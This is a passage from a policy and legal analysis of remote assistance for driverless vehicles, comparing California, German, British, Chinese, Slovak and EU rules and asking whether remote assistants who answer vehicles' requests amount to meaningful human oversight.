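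California's rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers much as SAE does. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed both definitions after companies complained that its draft did not match industry standards. But the definition of a remote assistant in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* omits SAE's term "event-driven" and includes a person who alerts the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Someone who notices a problem before the vehicle does, and tells it to stop, can therefore be a remote assistant in California.

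Companies must train remote assistants and certify them for their tasks, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Assistants must have a driving licence and be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow emergency crews' instructions. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, have no points for negligent driving, and hold the right class of licence for the vehicle.

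The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same requirements to commercial services as to tests. These requirements bind a manufacturer "that provides remote operations support", so they regulate assistants where a company uses them but do not require a company to respond to its vehicles' requests for help.

Before a driverless test or a commercial launch, the company must also describe its remote operations in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must include the triggers for remote assistance, the response times, the data that assistants see, and the average and maximum latency. This gives the DMV much of the information that the companies withheld from Markey. But the rule requires no particular response time or latency, and the description need not include how often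 vehicles request help.

#### Hours of work

A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty. The committee notes that other remote drivers have no such limit, although a California taxi driver may not exceed 12 hours in 24. It mentions no limit for remote assistants.

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts three or four days a week, according to Interiano. They work in Texas and Pennsylvania, but the gap in the rules could soon matter in California, which now lets companies apply for permits for heavy driverless trucks. A tired assistant can still misread a picture, even if answering a few questions an hour is easier than steering a truck. Aurora's breaks and fatigue reporting are the company's own policy.

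#### Which stoppages count

Companies no longer have to report *disengagements*, which are when automated driving ended because of a failure or for safety. The DMV found that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary interventions. Companies now report system failures and "vehicle immobilizations" instead.

A vehicle is immobilised under this rule if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it, drive it at the scene or drive it remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while waiting for an assistant's answer, then drives on, does not meet the definition. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's blackout, only the 60 or so that ended in a manual retrieval would clearly count as immobilisations. The new reports may therefore miss most of the traffic disruption caused by delays in answering vehicles'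 requests.

#### Tickets without a fine

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the officer marks the case as dangerous, the deadline is 24 hours, according to the committee.

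The notice goes to the company even if an assistant's wrong answer led to the violation. This is sensible because the company chose the question, the assistant's training and how much the car relies on the answer. But the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The California Assembly Transportation Committee also points out that police need not send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to forward the notice.

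The DMV's stronger sanction is action against a company's permit. It once had few options between doing nothing and suspending or revoking the permit, but it can now restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads, or require a safety driver. In November the DMV used the phrase "imminent hazard" about Waymo. The rules define this as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can be finished.

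### A person on the telephone

California requires a human to be available to emergency crews. Under section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must staff a telephone line whenever it has a driverless vehicle on a public road. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Passenger vehicles also need a two-way voice device that reaches a remote human operator within the same time, but heavy goods trucks don't need the device.

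These duties took effect on 1 July 2026, just over six months after the San Francisco blackout, when one dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline.

The section also requires the company to "continuously monitor the status" of every vehicle. The company can meet this duty with software that tracks each car's position and whether it is moving, without having a person watch the road through the car's cameras.

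The statute is more demanding about the operator who answers the telephone, who must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody can understand what surrounds each of several thousand cars. A workable reading is that the operator must be able to find any car on a map and open its cameras immediately. The committee's summary of the DMV rules refers only to awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". A court or the DMV may still have to settle what the statute means.

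The statute lists three powers the operator should have: to immobilise the vehicle, to let an emergency official move it, or to make it move as the official directs. Because the list uses "or", a company could argue that the power to immobilise is enough, although this would be useless to an ambulance crew blocked by the car. The DMV's rule is better because it separately requires remote staff to be able to follow the crew's instructions.

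Emergency officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This works even if no car detects the emergency.

### What SB 1246 changes in 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. Its main requirements apply from 1 July 2028.

The most important provision for event-driven assistance concerns staffing. California will require companies to answer requests from their vehicles as well as from the fire service. A company will have to ensure that its remote staff can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested", unless a wider telecommunications failure prevents it. It must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in its own planning.

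The "immediately" standard is hard to meet if it means that no request may ever wait. Even a well-staffed fleet leaves a few requests waiting on an ordinary day, and a storm can make hundreds of cars wait at once. The DMV would do better to define a maximum wait and require companies to meet it even during a power cut.

*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from the senator's office, presents the bill as putting companies "on the hook" for emergency failures. A company would have to send a local technician immediately when a vehicle is stuck and obstructing traffic, or when an emergency official requests one. The technician would have to be able to move or tow the vehicle. A city could seek up to $5,000 for each violation of the dispatch rules, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

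Those 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician. If a dispatcher cannot get through, the company may argue that the period never began, so the penalty depends on the hotline working. The penalties are also modest. Even if all 63 cars that staff or others had to retrieve after the blackout had met the conditions, the penalties would have totaled at most $630,000, at $10,000 each.

For cars without manual controls, such as Tesla's Cybercab, remote staff must be able to put the car in neutral so that people can push it, make it move as an official directs, or switch it off. The law again joins these options with "or". If the car still cannot be moved, the company must send a technician or a tow truck.

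Companies will also have to give the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times, obstructions and requests from emergency officials, and the department will publish statistics for each company. Companies will not have to report how often the vehicles themselves request help, so they can keep that figure secret after 2028, as all seven did when Markey asked for it.

#### A narrower law than the first draft

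An earlier version of the bill, which the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes, would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the bill's "arbitrary prescriptions". The criticism is fair for the ratio, because a fixed ratio does not guarantee prompt answers or adjust for how often the cars need them.

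The earlier version would also have required remote assistants to be in the United States and hold California licences. The enacted rule, section 38754, applies only to remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle.

Waymo can keep its remote assistants in the Philippines because the act defines them separately from remote drivers. The legislature's findings refer to both groups, and one finding is that people "providing remote input" must be in the country because of latency. But findings explain a law's purpose and do not create duties.

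The location rule may not change any company's present practice. According to Markey's office, Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and Waymo denies that those staff drive the cars. Even if the DMV decided that Waymo's 2 mph tool was remote driving, the staff who are allowed to use it are already in the United States. The rule mainly prevents a future service in which people abroad steer cars in California.

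### Assistants abroad and foreign licences

Waymo employs about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines and requires them to hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects to this arrangement on three grounds besides latency. Road rules differ between countries, so a foreign licence does not show that an assistant knows American rules. An overseas centre may be subject to foreign data-protection and cybersecurity law. And no other company in the investigation takes these risks, which suggests a robotaxi service can operate without taking them.

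Waymo's McNamara replied that the overseas assistants never drive the cars and are trained on local American road rules. Waymo continuously verifies their licences and requires good English, a clean driving record and drug tests. Every three months, 45 per cent of its assistants take a random drug and alcohol test. Vendors employ the overseas staff under Waymo's supervision, and the senior team in the United States handles complex emergencies.

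McNamara also defended having centres in several places, saying that if one fails, Waymo can move its work to another. This is a good argument for spreading centres out, but Waymo could get the same protection from a third American centre.

California's DMV confirmed to the state Assembly's Transportation Committee that a licence from another country counts as valid, so companies can run remote operations from abroad under the April rules.

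A driving licence is a rough test of what an assistant needs to know. A Michigan licence does not test Texas traffic law, and the assistant who wrongly cleared the Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin was working in Michigan. That assistant had to judge whether the bus's signals were active, which requires careful observation more than knowledge of the law. Motional has a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. They may interpret a street scene as well as anyone, and Markey's office distinguishes their case from Waymo's.

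The office is right that assistants need to know the rules where the car is. Testing them directly on the rules of every place they serve would establish this better than either an American or a Philippine licence. Location matters more for accountability, because an American investigator can more easily inspect a centre or compel a witness to testify in Arizona than in the Philippines. A company that keeps staff abroad could reduce this difficulty by giving regulators full access to its recordings and employees as a condition of its permit.

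### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany wrote event-driven intervention into law before California did. Its autonomous driving act, in force since July 2021, added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. These sections allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system.

Section 1e requires a vehicle that can perform the driving task in its approved area without a driver's intervention and without permanent monitoring by the technical supervisor. The law therefore does not require constant watching, and a design that is safe only while somebody watches a screen would not qualify.

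The supervisor's main role is to grant exceptions to traffic rules that the software may not grant itself, through a procedure that resembles Motional's. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a lorry, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. Under section 1f, the supervisor assesses the proposal and may release the vehicle to carry it out if the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

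The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. American companies voluntarily promise the same check. Both checks are weak when the person is mistaken about a fact rather than a path.

The supervisor must deactivate the system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. After the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic. Most of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. The supervisor can deactivate the system at any other time, but has no general duty to look for a reason to do so.

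German law requires a permanent connection between the vehicle and its supervisor, but the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so it is never supposed to operate beyond the supervisor's reach. California's current rules require a staffed telephone line but do not require a person to answer the vehicle itself.

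Germany's 2022 implementing regulation required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification, a driving licence and training from the manufacturer, whereas California requires a licence and certified training. The German drafters evidently considered the job technical, although some of it, such as recognising a school bus's signals, does not require an engineering degree.

The vehicle's registered keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, and is liable for damage regardless of fault. The limit on that liability for death and injury is €10 million for these vehicles, twice the usual amount. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. A supervisor who acts carelessly can be personally liable, but an injured person can claim compensation from the keeper without proving carelessness.

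Remote driving falls under a separate regulation, which Germany introduced on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial.

### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes continuous monitoring incompatible with self-driving. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot get a vehicle authorised as self-driving while relying on a safety driver, on board or remote, to prevent crashes.

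The Act creates the role of *user-in-charge* for cars that may hand control back to a person, and defines it as someone inside the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. The user-in-charge need not watch the road, but must respond to a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. That immunity ends if they fail to take over by the end of the transition period.

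A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, usually a company. The operator has general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them, which goes further than answering requests. But the operator can use software, sensors and staff to detect problems, and section 1 rules out a person who watches in order to intervene immediately. The Act leaves detailed requirements for operators to regulations.

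The company that obtains a vehicle's authorisation is responsible for how the vehicle drives and can be fined or ordered to correct faults. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false information, can be a crime. If a self-driving car injures someone, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

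Much of this is not yet in operation. The 2024 Act became law on 20 May that year, but the full system depends on regulations that the government planned to have in place in the second half of 2027. It planned to start a permit scheme for pilots of driverless passenger services sooner, in spring 2026.

### China and Slovakia

China's national rules for remote staff are still provisional. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis in cities that allow such officers. Driverless goods vehicles should in principle carry a safety officer on board. The guidelines do not specify how closely the remote officer must watch, but a limit of three vehicles per officer suggests that officers are meant to supervise the vehicles rather than answer requests from a shared queue.

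A mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles was going through approval in July 2026, according to Huang. It would set requirements for the vehicles, but a city's permit would still determine much of what the remote officer has to do.

Cities also have their own rules on responsibility. In Shenzhen, regulations in force since August 2022 make the owner or manager of a fully driverless vehicle liable for an accident that is the vehicle's fault, so a victim does not have to pursue the remote officer first. If a defect caused the accident, the owner can then seek to recover the damages from the manufacturer.

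Slovakia's rules apply from 1 December 2026. According to the transport analyst Jozef Drahovský, cited by the Slovak news site Refresher, a supervising operator must work in a control centre in Slovakia, be over 18, have three years' driving experience and be trained by the manufacturer. The operator may watch several cars at once but drive only one at a time.

This limit reflects the fact that remote driving takes a person's whole attention. But an operator who takes control of one car can no longer watch the others, so the company needs either a colleague to take them over or cars that can manage unobserved. Drahovský's account does not establish whether the law requires constant watching or merely permits one person to supervise several vehicles.

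He also argues that a human always remains responsible because artificial intelligence has no legal personality. This does not follow, because a company has legal personality and can pay damages or lose its licence, as the British and German systems show. Prosecuting the operator for an error that only the software could have detected would punish the person least able to prevent it.

Slovak law requires each automated vehicle to keep a recording of the 30 seconds before a safety incident and the 10 seconds after it. If a vehicle requested help a minute before a crash, the recording would not include the request. Investigators would need the company's logs to learn what the operator saw and answered. No vehicle had received authorisation when Drahovský gave his account.

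### United Nations and European Union rules

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022, Article 34*bis*, treats that requirement as met when a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The convention therefore no longer rules out a vehicle with no driver, and leaves each country to decide whether a remote person must be available.

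UN Regulation 157 governs takeover requests in Level 3 cars. In 2026, a UN working party sent the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which would also cover driverless vehicles. A vote was planned for June. New regulations take effect only after countries have had six months to object, so this one could not be in force by November. It focuses on manufacturers, which would need a safety management system, a safety case and a way of monitoring vehicles after sale. Licensing remote staff would remain up to each country.

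Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set out the European Union's technical rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It provides for a "remote intervention operator" where the manufacturer's safety concept uses one. The operator may help from outside the vehicle but may not drive it, and the ADS continues to perform the dynamic driving task.

#### How far the AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal description of human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system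 safely.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 thus requires that people be able to monitor the system, but not that one person watch one machine without a break.

Article 14 also does not apply directly to the ADS of a type-approved car. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle approval, from nearly all of its requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take those requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. A robotaxi company therefore cannot violate Article 14 through the design of its ADS, but a later vehicle regulation could contain a duty modelled on it.

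### The rules compared

The table gives the position in November 2026. "Available" means available to the vehicle, unless it states otherwise.

| Law and status | Must a person be available? | Must that person watch? | What may the person do? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal: no standard for remote assistance | No | No | The company decides | The manufacturer, for safety defects |
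| California: in force | Yes, to emergency crews, within 30 seconds | No, but the company must monitor each vehicle's status | Advise, immobilise, or drive if qualified as a remote driver | The manufacturer, through notices and its permit |
| California, SB 1246: from July 2028 | Yes, "immediately" | As above | As above; remote drivers must be in the United States | As above, with civil penalties for blocking emergency crews |
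| Germany: in force since 2021 | Yes, over a permanent connection | No | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system | The keeper, regardless of fault; a careless supervisor can also be liable |
| Great Britain, 2024 Act: not fully in operation | A user-in-charge in the car, or a licensed operator | No; the operator must detect problems | Take over in the car; regulations will settle remote powers | The authorised company and the operator; the insurer pays victims first |
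| China: trial guidelines; national standard awaiting approval | Yes, one remote officer for up to three taxis, where a city allows it | Probably, though the guidelines do not settle how closely | Depends on the city's permit | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |
| Slovakia: from December 2026, as Drahovský describes it | Yes, in a Slovak control centre | Supervision of several cars; constancy unclear | Watch several cars, drive one | A human, according to Drahovský |
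| European Union vehicle rules: in force | Only if the safety concept uses a remote operator | No general duty | Intervene without driving | The manufacturer, for approval; national law, for damage |
| United Nations regulation on ADSs: not yet in force | A matter for national law | A matter for national law | A matter for national law | The manufacturer, for approval |

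## Whether a person who is called by the machine oversees it

German law calls the person who answers a driverless vehicle's requests for help a technical supervisor, but does not require that person to watch the vehicle. A supervisor in the ordinary sense notices mistakes and can correct them. A remote assistant may do both for only ten seconds in an hour, while responding to a request.

### In, on and out of the loop

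Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, defined three terms that are now common. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon can select a target and fire only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it can select and fire by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts without any human input.

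A safety driver is on the loop for a whole shift, because the car drives itself and the driver can take the wheel at any moment. But a remote assistant's position relative to the loop changes within a single request.

| Moment | Can the car act without the assistant? | Can the assistant correct it? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives and has sent no request | Yes | No | Out of the loop |
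| The car waits at a dark traffic light for confirmation | No | Yes | In the loop |
| The car has requested advice but is still looking for its own answer | Yes | Yes, if the answer arrives in time | Half in |
| The car follows a suggested path while the assistant still has the video open | Yes | Only if the assistant has a stop command | On the loop at best |
| The assistant has moved on to another car | Yes | No | Out of the loop |

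Zoox is therefore right that its staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, but a request does not always put them there, since the ADS may resolve the situation itself or reject their answer. The phrase "half in" comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention operators "in or on, or half in" the loop and doubt that a person's place in the loop determines whether that person is in control.

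### Meaningful human control

One objection is that a person can be in the loop and control very little. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no information to base a decision on. Another person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. Critics of autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but engineers could not design for it without a detailed theory of what the phrase meant.

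Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on the work of Fischer and Ravizza, two philosophers of free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

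*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The test is whether it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if either had been different. Software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies fails this test. Its answers were right, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

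At a school bus, a car passes this test if it would stay stopped with the bus's signals on and would proceed with them off. A car that just obeys its assistant responds to the assistant's answer instead of the signals. The answer usually matches the signals, but in Austin an assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a bus's signals were off. Assistants therefore improve tracking when they supply facts that the software would miss, and weaken it when their mistakes outweigh the software's own good evidence.

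The reasons that the system tracks need not be the assistant's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require automated vehicles to follow the traffic rules that society makes through its public authorities, and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. A robotaxi that refuses an assistant's instruction to pass a stopped school bus can therefore be under better human control than one that obeys. This seems right, because the law reflects the reasons of many more people than the assistant's instruction does.

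*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who helps design or use it and who can understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The link can be to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

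The condition fails if different people hold the two kinds of understanding. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The result is what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls a responsibility gap, a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Veluwenkamp also finds current accounts of meaningful human control ambiguous, so a company could not yet use them as a checklist.

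Remote assistance can divide understanding in the same way. An assistant knows that a wrong answer may hurt someone, but may not know how much weight the ADS gives the answer. An engineer knows the weight, but may assume that a trained person will catch the software's mistakes. A safety manager who knows how often the assistant and the software are each wrong, and approves the service on that basis, would satisfy the condition.

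Van den Hoven had earlier argued that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips this check and the aircraft's automation later stops them from avoiding a collision, the pilot may be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make such checks possible. A remote assistant cannot inspect the car's software, so the company has to explain what the car will do after each possible answer and whether the assistant can take an answer back.

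Neither condition requires anyone to be in contact with the vehicle while it drives. A driverless car could meet both without any assistants, and having an assistant on every trip would not ensure that it met either.

### Errors the vehicle does not report

A more direct argument against calling event-driven assistance oversight has four steps:

1. To oversee a system, a person must be able to find errors that the system does not report.
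2. A remote assistant sees only what the vehicle submits.
3. An assistant therefore cannot find unreported errors.
4. Remote assistance alone is therefore not oversight.

The opening premise is too strong, although it has some support in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which overseers should be able to monitor a system for anomalies. An appeal court oversees lower courts without searching their files for mistakes, because the losing party can bring the mistakes to it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) made a similar point about the US Congress, whose members sometimes inspect agencies as a police patrol would but often rely on "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups complain.

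An overseer can therefore wait for a call, as long as someone other than the system being overseen can make it. With remote assistance, the vehicle usually decides whether to call, even though its decisions are the ones that may need correcting. Riders and police officers can also raise the alarm, but only if they are present and notice the problem in time. A better premise is that the overseer must be able to learn of errors through a channel that the system does not control.

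The vehicle usually determines when an assistant looks, but once the video is open, the assistant may notice things that were not part of the vehicle's request. How much an assistant can notice beyond the request depends on the company. Tesla's staff, for example, cannot connect to a car at will, so they cannot look for problems unprompted.

Three imaginary vehicles test the argument.

The argument is most convincing when a vehicle does not request help, because even a perfect assistant would then make no difference. For example, a car's software may wrongly classify a closed lane as open with high confidence, and the car drives into it, as Waymo's cars did before California barred them from its freeways. Suppose a fleet's software would make 1,000 errors in a month, but it requests help in 900 of those cases and assistants answer 98 per cent of the requests correctly. They prevent 882 errors,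 and of the 118 that remain, 100 never reached a person. Halving the number of errors that never reach a person would prevent 49 more errors, compared with nine from halving the assistants' error rate.

**A misleading question from the vehicle.** Police have closed a whole road, and the car prompts an assistant to choose which of the two lanes is open. An assistant who considers only the lanes will choose the emptier one. A more careful assistant will see the patrol cars parked across the road farther on and find an error that the vehicle did not report, so the argument's third step is false in this case. But the discovery is useful only if the assistant can pass it on, which is impossible if the screen offers only "left" and "right". Companies should provide a button that rejects the question and keeps the car where it is.

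In one case, a car blocking an ambulance reports its problem, and an assistant correctly suggests reversing three metres. The ADS mistakes a plastic sheet for a solid object and refuses. The assistant has been told about the problem but cannot override the refusal, which shows that an overseer needs both information about problems and the power to correct the system. The companies stress that the ADS can reject any advice. This is a sensible protection against bad advice, but also a reason not to call the adviser an overseer.

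A company could reduce this last difficulty by having the ADS obey any order to stop, provided it can stop safely, while still checking every order to move. The assistant would then have the power to stop the car, which every overseer needs. This change would not help the ambulance, because the car has already stopped and somebody in the street would have to move it.

With the weaker premise, the conclusion stands. An assistant who only answers the vehicle's requests is an adviser, however good the advice.

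### Overseeing the fleet instead of the car

In many hospitals, a junior doctor on night duty can phone a senior colleague at home. During the call, the senior doctor only gives advice. She supervises the junior because she also decides which cases require a call, reads the notes the next morning, and can stop the junior from treating patients alone. A robotaxi company divides these tasks among many people, most of whom never answer a request from a car.

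The best reply to the argument is that people oversee the fleet even if nobody oversees each car. Engineers decide when the cars must request help, managers decide where they may drive, investigators study incidents, and regulators can order a recall or restrict a permit. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company judges before deployment whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, then checks its predictions against data from the road. Fleet-level work also has an advantage over a safety driver's, because one software correction can reach thousands of cars.

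The companies keep some of the records needed for this work. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the company's tool, and it links the session to the assistant's account. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. May Mobility records assistants' screens, so a reviewer can find out what an assistant saw even though the company does not keep the streamed raw data after the session ends.

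But records of remote sessions cover only the occasions when somebody opened a session, so a reviewer who studies nothing else will miss the same errors that the assistants miss. Finding those errors requires reviewing ordinary driving as well, for example a random 1 per cent of it. At Waymo's four million miles a week, that would be 40,000 miles a week.

| If the cars make an unreported error once every | Errors in the fleet each week | Errors in the 1 per cent sample |
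|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 400 | 4 a week |
| 100,000 miles | 40 | 2 every 5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 miles | 4 | 1 every 25 weeks |

If the vehicles travelled at 15 mph, watching the sample in real time would take about 2,700 hours a week, the full-time work of 67 people. Software could save most of that labour by selecting suspicious stretches, but the reviewers would again depend on what software flags. Random checks are therefore good at finding common faults, but a crash or a complaint is more likely to reveal rare ones.

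Koopman asks how a company would learn that its cars break traffic rules before people shame it on social media. Atlanta had no cameras like those on Austin's school buses, so reports there depended on people who happened to be watching. Koopman also argues that if the fault behind Waymo's school bus violations was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it alone, and if it was new, Waymo's testing had failed to catch it and the safe miles the company cites came from different software. Waymo's recall report suggests the fault was new, at least for the citations it covers. If the software keeps changing, a long safety record is weaker evidence than it appears.

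Finding an error is of little use if nobody acts on it. Waymo, for example, refused to suspend service in Austin at school times. People who knew about the violations made that decision, so it may well have been under meaningful human control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which separates control from good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

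Koopman suggests opening such decisions to people outside the company. He says a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and he proposes a points system that would force a company to suspend or restrict its service after repeated violations. This is a good idea because it would set the consequence before anyone knows which company will face it. When he wrote, he could find no state that had penalised Waymo for its school bus violations. California's freeway ban has since shown that a state can restrict a fleet, but it came almost six months after seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area.

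Federal investigators have limited power because the NTSB's recommendations are not binding. Koopman lists six recommendations, going back to 2015, on which the board rated the response of NHTSA or the Department of Transportation unacceptable. He expected the board's final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months. Oversight at this pace can protect children at bus stops a year or two later, but it is too slow to intervene when a child is about to step out in front of a car.

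The reply therefore shows that people can oversee driverless cars without watching them, but that oversight lies outside the assistant's job. A company that wants to demonstrate human oversight should point to its reviewers, its limits on service and its willingness to stop, rather than to the number of assistants on duty, which is largely irrelevant.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

TÜV SÜD, the certification company that audited Waymo in 2025, is one of the few outsiders to have closely examined a remote assistance programme. Waymo (2025) describes two audits that took several months.

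In the audit of remote assistance, TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo trains its assistants and how they work, and spent several days observing a centre. It concluded that Waymo's policies and practices follow the AVSC's best practice. McNamara told Markey that the audit also covered cybersecurity. In the other audit, TÜV SÜD read policies and interviewed staff to examine how Waymo manages its safety case. It found that the process meets another AVSC best practice and the international standard ISO 15026-2.

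An audit of this kind compares what a company does with what a document recommends. According to Interiano, the AVSC's best practice includes guidance on training assistants and responding to triggers, so an auditor can check whether Waymo has suitable procedures and whether staff follow them. This is useful because a company can easily write a good training manual that its staff don't use, and an auditor who spent several days in an operations centre would probably notice.

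The audit does not establish how often assistants are wrong. Waymo's announcement does not give an error rate, the number of sessions the auditors examined or a list of shortcomings. Like a short certification test, the audit could not have measured a low error rate unless the auditors scored hundreds of answers.

An auditor who works from a best practice also misses what it leaves out, and in this case the industry wrote the best practice. TÜV SÜD had already evaluated Waymo's programme for police and firefighters when Waymo announced the two audits in November 2025. A month later, a San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline, and in January an assistant gave the wrong answer in Austin. These failures do not prove that the auditors were careless, because a company can follow every recommended procedure and still have too few people answering the telephone during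 a power cut, unless the procedure includes a test for one.

The audit of the safety case has a similar limit. TÜV SÜD checked how Waymo builds and manages its argument for safety, not whether the argument is correct. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group the Center for Auto Safety, shows what a more demanding system might require. The Center wants regulators to ask whether a company's driverless service has passed a safety case audit by competent, independent auditors. A regulator who required such an audit could also demand the full report, including any criticisms.

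Aviation shows the risk of examining a machine and its operator separately. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that regulators certify an autopilot as software. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though research has found that people take over badly in those conditions. No certificate covers the interaction between the two, so after a crash the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. Testing a robotaxi and its assistant together would mean using recorded scenes with known answers and measuring how often the two reach the wrong decision.

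### Who takes the blame for a wrong answer

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over it. Other writers call such people "liability sponges".

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged-pipe problem that started the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

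The table compares the people in four of Elish's cases with the assistant in Austin.

| Person | What they could know | What they could do | Where the blame went at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | That something was wrong, from misleading instruments | Override the safety system | The operators |
| Pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 | That the aircraft was in trouble, from confusing alarms | Lower the nose to recover from the stall | The pilots |
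| Technicians using the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s | Almost nothing; the screen indicated that the machine had given no dose | Repeat the treatment | The manufacturer's software |
| Uber's safety driver in Tempe | What was on the road, if she looked | Brake or steer | Largely the safety driver |
| Waymo's assistant in Austin | What the car's cameras showed | Answer the question | Largely Waymo |

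The Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, but its technicians were not blamed. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a dramatic accident, when the public wants an explanation and the operator is the most visible person involved.

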